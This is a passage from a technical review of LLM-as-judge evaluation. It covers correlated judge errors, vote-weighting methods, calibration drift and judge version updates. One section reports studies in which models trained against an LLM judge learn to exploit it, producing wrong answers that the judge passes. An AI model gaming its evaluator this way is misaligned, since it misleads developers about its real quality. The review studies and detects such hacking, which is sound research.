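Errors can be correlated simply because some items are harder than others. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing ten labels at random from each item's annotations. The simulated people have no habits in common, but their panels still held only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. On MNLI, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, all of it due to differences between items. The models' correlation was almost five times as high. Panels of real people, who carry their habits from one item to the next, might hold fewer effective votes than the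 simulated panels.

Kohli tried to remove the effect of difficulty by sorting items into three groups according to how much people disagreed on them. This explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%, and using ten groups explained 13.5%. But this method misses items that are hard for models but not for people, like those in the invented panel.

Some of the shared "errors" may also be reasonable answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but on 22 of those, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the label counted as correct. This can't fully explain the shared errors, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes.

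### Do models from different companies err differently?

Developers often mix models from different companies in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
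|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Comparing pairs of models with each other is more informative than comparing their agreement with random guessing, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. On HuggingFace, sharing a basic architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 7. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

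Kohli's panel shows the same pattern. The average error correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. If accurate models generally share more errors, panels of newer judges will not necessarily be more independent.

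Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. For a typical pair of models, the gaps between their ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models' errors are shared, because a mistake in the human rating shifts every model's gap in the same direction. Wrong human labels have the same effect in Kohli's data.

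Shared errors also distort the scores a judge gives. Suppose a judge answers 100 questions itself, gets 80 right, and passes any answer that matches its own. A weaker model gets 60 right, and 57 of those are among the judge's 80. The judge passes the 57 and fails the other three. Both models are wrong on 17 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of them, the judge also passes about ten wrong answers. The weaker model then scores 67% instead of 60%. If the two models are closely related and agree on 97% of the questions they both get wrong, as two Llama models on Helm did, the score is 73%.

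In Kim and colleagues' experiments, judges of this kind generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models related to them, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model it grades.

### Why ordinary weights did so little

Kohli compared several ways of combining the votes. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
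|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene, no human labels | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights from correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Expected from independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Dawid–Skene and accuracy weights closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the bottom row. Kohli concludes that the problem is the correlation between the judges and that no weighting can extract a third independent vote.

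The accuracy weights were a weak test of this. On a task with two labels, they can overturn a 5–4 majority only if the four judges' accuracies add up to more than the other five's. Even if all four matched the best AlphaNLI judge's accuracy of 91.2%, the other five would have to average less than 73%. That is unlikely in a panel whose majority is right 88.7% of the time, so it is unsurprising that the AlphaNLI and RewardBench results match the majority vote exactly. The log-odds weights from Bayes' rule would do little better on MNLI, where the judges' accuracies range from 64% to 72%. If MNLI had two labels, these weights would overturn only one of the 126 possible 5–4 splits.

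The weights in the fourth row favour judges whose errors are less correlated with the other judges' errors. Suppose that two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and 0.16 with a third judge's. In the simplest version of this method, the weights are 28%, 28% and 43%, whatever the judges' accuracies. The extra weight on the third judge helps if that judge is accurate and hurts if it isn't, which may be why the method closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but fell below the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

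Using only the best judge amounts to putting all the weight on one model. This closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. These figures are slightly too high because Kohli used the same labels to pick the best judge and to score it, but chance is unlikely to explain a 6.5-point lead on 1,000 items. So picking a judge with human labels could improve on the majority vote for three of the four tasks, even though accuracy weights did not.

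### Separating quality from a shared taste

Zhao and colleagues designed CARE to separate quality from the other influences that judges share, such as a bias towards long answers.

The version for graded scores, CARE-SVD, extends Varma and colleagues' way of splitting the inverse covariance matrix. Where they had one multiplication table for the true label, CARE-SVD allows one per hidden influence:

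Σ⁻¹ = S − (λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …).

S contains the direct links between judges. Each u lists how strongly each judge is tied to one influence, and λ is that influence's overall strength. Once CARE identifies which u corresponds to quality, it uses that u to weight the judges' scores.

Many different sets of u's can give the same sum. Zhao and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, apart from signs and order, if the influences are independent, differ in strength and affect the judges in perpendicular patterns. Two patterns are perpendicular if multiplying each judge's two numbers together and adding up the products gives zero. This happens, for example, when four judges respond equally to quality, while two of them prefer long answers and the other two prefer short ones just as strongly. If all four prefer both good answers and long ones, every product is positive, so the exact guarantee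 doesn't cover a preference for length that the whole panel shares.

A small overlap between the patterns causes a small error, and the error from limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Both errors grow when two influences have similar strengths. For larger overlaps, Zhao and colleagues subtract the other influences' weights from the quality weights. This improved results in a simulation where the influences overlapped, but made them slightly worse in one where they did not.

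The CARE-Tensor version handles outputs that are either good or bad and either have or lack some distracting feature, which makes four kinds of output. It sorts the judges into three groups with no direct links between them, multiplies scores from all three groups, and averages the products over many items. These averages can determine the typical scores for each kind of output, whereas averages of two-way products fit several solutions. The patterns no longer have to be perpendicular, but the three groups' scores must be independent once both hidden properties are known. With p judges and n items, the error shrinks in proportion to √(p log p / n).

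Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with up to 20 small judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent on tasks with two possible labels:

| Task | Majority vote | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 51.7 | 55.1 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| Toxic comments | 69.1 | 69.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
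| Better response (PKU) | 70.1 | 72.6 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Safer response (PKU) | 69.8 | 71.7 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 62.6 | 63.4 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Preferred summary | 60.0 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat the plain average on all six tasks, by a mean of 5.5 points. CARE-SVD beat the plain average on only three tasks and did much worse on one. Dawid–Skene scored about 15 points below the majority vote on the two PKU tasks.

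CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on each of six other datasets, which had graded scores. The largest reduction in error that Zhao and colleagues report, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote over grades, which is a poor way to combine numbers. On the same dataset, the reduction relative to a plain average was 9%. Compared with the best alternative on each dataset, the reductions ranged from 3% to 25%.

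These results also depended on human labels. CARE learns its weights without them, but Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of the data, with labels, to choose the strength of its penalties. For a dataset of 5,000 items, that is 750 labels. A developer could also use that many to pick the best judge or fit weights directly, and the published comparison includes neither option.

Zhao and colleagues found some direct evidence that CARE separates length from quality. They added an artificial judge that scored answers by their length. CARE-SVD strongly linked this judge and one small Gemma model to the second influence, but found almost no link between that influence and two human raters. But this is an easy case, because so few of the judges responded to length.

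### Using the pattern of agreement

The Ising model of Balasubramanian and colleagues describes the links between judges without naming a cause. With a vote of 1 for yes and 0 for no, it calculates

log odds = b₀ + Σ aⱼvⱼ + Σ bⱼₖvⱼvₖ,

where the last sum covers every pair of judges. If the links between judges are the same for good and bad outputs, every bⱼₖ is zero and the rule is an ordinary weighted vote, with weights that allow for redundant judges. If the links differ, two yes votes together can mean more or less than the same votes counted separately.

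In one example, three linked judges vote no, yes, yes. The correct probability of a positive label is 4%, but a model that uses each judge's true error rates and assumes independence gives 97%. This example is unusual because two of the three judges are wrong more often than right, and this pattern of votes occurs on only 0.25% of items. Across all vote patterns, assuming independence lowers accuracy from 86.2% to 83.8%.

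Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that the loss can persist however many judges there are, even if each one beats chance. Suppose that half of the outputs are good. On bad outputs, a moderate majority of the judges votes no. On good outputs, nearly all of them vote yes 80% of the time, and nearly all vote no the other 20%. The independent model rejects every good output that nearly all the judges vote against, so its error rate stays at 10%. A rule that passes any output on which the judges nearly all agree, even if they agree on no, makes almost no errors. Developers would need strong evidence before trusting that rule, because it would pass bad outputs if the judges nearly all rejected them.

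The proofs concern an ideal rule whose parameters are known, and learning those parameters from votes is harder. With six judges, the model has 43 parameters if the links between judges differ for good and bad outputs, and 28 if they don't. Six yes-or-no votes give 63 independent pattern frequencies, which is enough in principle for either version. With four judges, the fuller model has 21 parameters but only 15 frequencies to fit them to. Even with enough frequencies, the solution may not be unique, and Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open when their fitting procedure finds the right one.

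In the experiments described earlier, a model that let the links between judges differ by class scored seven or eight points higher than weights that assumed independence, which had gained only one to three points over an unweighted vote. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the model to unlabelled votes but adjusted its settings by hand for the best performance, which may have inflated the model's gain.

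### Do the results conflict?

Most of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared:

| | Kohli | Zhao and colleagues | Balasubramanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 9, of similar accuracy on MNLI | Up to 20, very uneven | 6 |
| Methods tested | Fixed or learned weights | Models of hidden influences | Models of links between pairs |
| Settings chosen with human labels | None for Dawid–Skene | Yes, 15% of the data | Adjusted by hand |
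| Compared with the best single judge | Yes | No | No |
| Main result | Little or no gain over a majority vote | Gains on most tasks | Gains on all three tasks |

The spread in judge quality explains part of the difference. In Zhao and colleagues' length experiment, CARE found a close connection to quality for Mistral 7B and almost none for Llama 3.2 1B, so there was a useless judge to discount. In simulations by Balasubramanian and colleagues with six independent judges, learned weights raised accuracy only from 99.5% to 99.7% when all six were strong, but from 59.7% to 72.6% when the judges were weak and uneven. The Weaver and AGORA results also fit this pattern.

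But differences in the judges' accuracy don't explain everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Llama 4 models were on both Kohli's panel and Balasubramanian and colleagues', and most of the gain on the second panel came from modelling the links between judges, not from giving better judges more weight. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as ordinary weighting, but did not test CARE or an Ising model. The effective number of votes does not prove such a limit, because it measures only what averaging can achieve. Highly correlated votes can still identify the right label if the pattern of agreement between judges differs for good and bad outputs.

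Whether that happens depends on the task. In the invented panel with misleading items, the same items mislead every judge and the pattern of agreement is the same for both labels, so no set of weights can help much. On toxic comments or summaries, good and bad outputs may produce different patterns of agreement, which a richer model could learn.

The biggest remaining uncertainty is the choice of baseline. On three of Kohli's four tasks, the best judge beat the majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points, a range that includes CARE-Tensor's mean gain of 5.5 points over a plain average. Neither CARE nor the Ising model has been shown to beat the best judge on its own panel. A developer with enough labels to tune either method should therefore also use them to find the best judge, and keep the panel only if it beats that judge on held-out labels.

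## When does an accuracy measured on one sample stop holding?

An accuracy measured on one sample is an average over the kinds of items in that sample. It can stop holding when the mix of items changes, when a provider updates the judge, or when a developer trains a system on the judge's verdicts. If people disagree about the right answer, the accuracy also depends on whose labels the developer used.

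### One rule, several accuracies

Most of the label models described so far assume that a labelling function is equally accurate on every item, but this is not always true. Varma, He and colleagues (2016), in *Socratic Learning*, describe a rule used in finding mentions of diseases in medical abstracts, which rejected a candidate word if "anesthesia" appeared nearby. The rule was less accurate near the phrase "induction of", which is common in surgical reports, because those reports often name possible diseases.

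Suppose the rule is right in 90% of its votes away from that phrase and 50% near it. If a tenth of its votes are near the phrase, its average accuracy is 86%. In a collection of surgical reports where 60% of its votes are near the phrase, the average drops to 66%, even though the rule is the same. Its log-odds weight should then fall from 1.82 to 0.66. The average is misleading even in the original collection, because a vote should have a weight of 2.20 away from the phrase and zero near it.

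Socratic learning looks for such subsets without human labels:

1. Fit the label model and train an end model on its labels.
2. Find the items on which the two models disagree, and pick the feature, such as a word or phrase, that best predicts the disagreement.
3. Let every rule have a different accuracy on items with that feature, and refit both models.
4. Add more features until the results stop improving.

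Two or three features per task, out of thousands of candidates, were enough. This improved the end model by 0.9 to 3.3 points in all six comparisons with using one accuracy per rule. The method works only where the end model has learned something the rules missed. If the end model has copied a rule's mistake, the two models agree and the method does not find the subset.

Judges' accuracy varies between subsets too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on models that check answers during training, cites a checker that wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. Its average sensitivity is a poor predictor of how it would grade a system that is mostly asked hard questions.

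### Two ways a system's outputs can change

Sometimes only the share of good answers changes, as when the chatbot in the earlier example improved from 60% to 90%. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the figures are:

| | 60% good answers | 90% good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 88% |
| Share of passed answers that are good | 82% | 96% |
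| Share of failed answers that are bad | 82% | 44% |

The judge treats good and bad answers as before, but the last three figures change because they depend on how many of each there are. A correction that relies on any of them becomes biased. For example, if a developer multiplies the numbers of passed and failed answers by the old shares of each that were good, the result for the improved chatbot is 72% instead of 90%.

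Rogan–Gladen still gives 90%, because it relies only on sensitivity and specificity. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it was the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased when the calibration set had a different share of good answers than the test set.

The answers can also change in kind, and then Rogan–Gladen fails as well. Suppose the judge's specificity is 80% on short answers and 40% on long ones. If three-quarters of the bad answers are short, this averages 70%. A new version of the chatbot writes longer answers, so three-quarters of its bad answers are now long and the specificity drops to 50%. If 60% of answers are still good, the pass rate rises from 66% to 74%. With the old error rates, Rogan–Gladen gives

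(0.74 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 73%,

so the chatbot appears to have improved by 13 points when it has only become wordier. The correction makes the error worse, because it treats the whole rise in the pass rate as a rise in quality and scales it up.

Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and combining the results. This would fix the example, but it takes more labels. On long answers J is only 0.3, so any sampling error in the pass rate more than triples. Grouping also helps only with differences someone has thought to look for.

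### One calibration set for several systems

Two chatbots can differ in the same way as two versions of one chatbot. Fiedler works out the bias that results from measuring a judge on system B's answers and using those error rates to correct system A's score:

bias = [ π(s_A − s_B) − (1 − π)(t_A − t_B) ] / J_B,

where π is A's true score, and s and t are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each system's answers. In the biology comparison described earlier, Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its specificity was low on both, at 40% and 35%. The formula gives a bias of −46 points for Gemma, which explains most of the error: the shared correction put Gemma at 24% when its true score was 77%.

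Comparing J between the systems, as Fiedler recommends, can miss the most harmful differences, because J depends only on the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on B's answers, and 95% and 65% on A's. J is 0.6 for both. If 60% of A's answers are good, a correction that uses B's rates for both systems overrates A by 8 points, because the judge is more lenient on both good and bad answers from A.

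Engineering questions gave a similar result. Mistral Large's specificity was 64% on Gemma's answers and 80% on Qwen's, while its sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma's. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 21 points ahead, with an interval of 12 to 32, when its real lead was 1.2 points. Fiedler's checklist includes reporting both error rates as well as J, and it is safer to compare each error rate separately.

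In Fiedler's simulations, one system was truly 5 points better than the other, and the judge's J was 0.3 on the worse system. When J on the better system reached 0.6, the shared Rogan–Gladen correction gave a result further from the truth than the raw scores did. Tuned prediction-powered inference, which used separate labels for each system, kept the coverage of its intervals close to the intended 95%.

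Calibrating separately for each system need not require more labels. On the maths questions, where the shared correction wrongly put Gemma well behind, Fiedler also tried splitting the same total number of labels between the two systems. Tuned prediction-powered inference then put Gemma only 1 point behind, with an interval that included the true value.

Developers can reuse human labels more safely when they change the judge, because the labels apply to the answers and the new judge only has to grade the same answers again.

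### When a provider updates the judge

A judge can also change without the developer choosing a new one. As *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out, providers may update or retire models without notice.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured what updates do to scores. Twelve language models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The same essays and instructions went to the old and new versions of each model:

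| Update | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between one year and the next would see a large fall in scores even if its students wrote equally well. The correlation with human scores would not reveal the fall, since it rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. Correlation measures how well a judge ranks essays, and subtracting 133 points from every essay's score leaves the ranking unchanged.

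Using 100 human-scored essays to correct each version's average removes the spurious fall on average, but it doesn't make individual grades reliable. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

An update can also change which items a judge gets right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) kept the instructions fixed while replacing the model that graded how relevant passages were to a search, on a four-point scale. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with human grades from 56% to 36% with one set of instructions, but raised it from 39% to 45% with another. A newer model can therefore be a worse judge when it is given instructions tuned for the older one.

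Zhang and Yang sort these changes by what a developer can do about them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), they compared old and new versions of three open models on proposals for machine-learning research:

| What the update does | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Moves all the scores up or down but keeps the order | Recalibrate the scores |
| Changes the order of the items | Grade the old items again |
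| Gives most items the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Mistral Small failed in the last way. Version 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. Choosing at random would have changed 70%, so the new judge was not much better than chance. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone reading a few of them would have noticed nothing wrong. On code reviews, the same version could still tell good work from bad.

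### When a system learns to please the judge

Developers also use judges to train models, by rewarding a model for answers that the judge passes. The model then learns to produce whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers that look right.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school maths problems, with another model's verdict as the reward. The judges saw each answer but not the solution, and Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it initially passed 80% of correct answers. The table shows the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and three judges from the same family:

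| Size of judge | Wrong answers passed, before and after training | Accuracy on new problems, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

The judges were the same models throughout, and their specificity fell sharply because the answers changed. For example, the largest judge passed a wrong answer in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

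As a control, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The small model did not detectably improve, though a larger one, with 1.5 billion parameters, became 5 points more accurate. The short training run may therefore explain why the small model did not improve with the largest judge. It is harder to explain the drops in accuracy with the two weaker judges that way, because the small model's accuracy held steady with the answer key.

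An old calibration set is dangerous here because it can give a plausible but wrong estimate. Suppose the largest judge still passes 80% of correct answers after training. For a model that is right 33% of the time, the pass rate would be about 58%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the original error rates, would then put the model's accuracy at 65%, nearly twice the true value.

The problem also occurs in models larger than these tiny ones and with other kinds of training. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers from a model trained against a written list of criteria averaged 0.83 with the original grading and 0.42 when a language model regraded them. The problem can also occur without any change to a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a contract-analysis test with 47 cases, on which exploiting the judge raised the pass rate from 68% to 100%. Light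 optimisation may do little harm, though. Zhang and Yang let systems revise their work for a judge over six rounds and found no moderate or large gain that was specific to that judge.

A second judge can give an early warning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regularly grades the system being trained with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family. If the second judge's scores fall while the training judge's rise, the second judge being too harsh or too lenient by a constant amount can't explain it. When the scores diverge, the system is probably exploiting the training judge.

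The system may still be getting worse when both scores rise. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat the original model when strong judges applied the written criteria, but lost when the same class of judges compared overall quality without the criteria. The judges had applied the criteria properly, but the criteria left out qualities such as conciseness and factual precision.

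### What is accuracy when people disagree?

All of these calculations treat the human label as the truth. But people disagree about many outputs, and developers usually take the majority's label.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers. Everyone would pass 25 of them, everyone would fail another 25, and 60% of people would pass each of the remaining 50. Most people would pass 75 of the answers, so the chatbot scores 75% by majority label. A person picked at random would pass 55 on average, so the chance that a random user accepts a random answer is 55%. Both are legitimate scores, and the 20-point gap between them doesn't come from errors by an automated judge.

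A judge that always sides with the majority is 100% accurate against the majority labels. A randomly chosen person matches those labels only 80% of the time, so the judge appears better than people. The whole difference comes from the 50 disputed answers, because the judge and the people do equally well on the rest. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tests judges on code summaries and separates the items by how much the raters agreed. It reports that pooled labels often make judges appear to match or surpass humans when the raters disagree.

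If each answer instead gets one label from a random person, the same judge is 80% accurate. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity 56%, because on average 45 answers get a failing label and the judge passes 20 of them. These rates depend on how many answers are disputed. A chatbot that gives more disputed answers would lower the judge's measured specificity, even if the judge still always sided with the majority.

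The choice of label can also change which judge looks best. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), the usual method, which checks judges against a single label per item, can select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than the one other methods would select. Developers should keep the individual ratings, decide which score they want before choosing a judge, and report results separately for disputed items.

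Some differences between a judge and a person are too large for disagreement between people to explain. Sunkavalli also had judges grade English essays that two trained people had scored. The two people's average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient judges were 15% to 33% of the scale apart.

### Which outputs need new labels?

A developer can check whether an update has changed the judge by having it regrade a fixed set of old outputs. This needs no new human labels, and because the outputs are the same, differences in their quality cancel out. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five updates, while the fifth, the 19-point change, needed about 100. Zhang and Yang's version of the check takes about 200 gradings and also tests whether the judge ranks the outputs differently or gives them scores that are closer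 together. If the outputs already have human labels, the developer can also see whether the old or new judge is more accurate.

A fixed set can't be used to detect changes in the evaluated system, because it contains only old outputs. To detect them, people have to label a fresh random sample at intervals, and always after the developer has used the judge to train or select the system. If the judge's specificity has fallen from 70% to 50%, detecting the drop with 80% probability takes about 44 bad outputs, even if the 70% figure is exact. That means labelling about 110 random outputs if 40% are bad, or about 440 if 10% are bad.

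Comparing systems requires separate labels for each one. Within each system, stratified sampling can provide extra labels from groups where the judge is likely to behave differently, such as long answers or hard questions. Outputs used to tune the judge's instructions should not count towards its measured accuracy.

When two judges disagree on an output, one of them must be wrong, but labelling only those outputs misses the errors that both judges make. Suppose they agree on 90% of outputs and are both wrong on 5% of those, and the first judge is wrong on half of the other 10%. Out of 100 outputs, the first judge makes 5 errors where they disagree and 4.5 where they agree, so labelling only the disagreements would miss almost half of its errors. A system trained to score well with one judge may also produce answers that the other wrongly approves, in which case a larger share of the errors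 falls where the judges agree.
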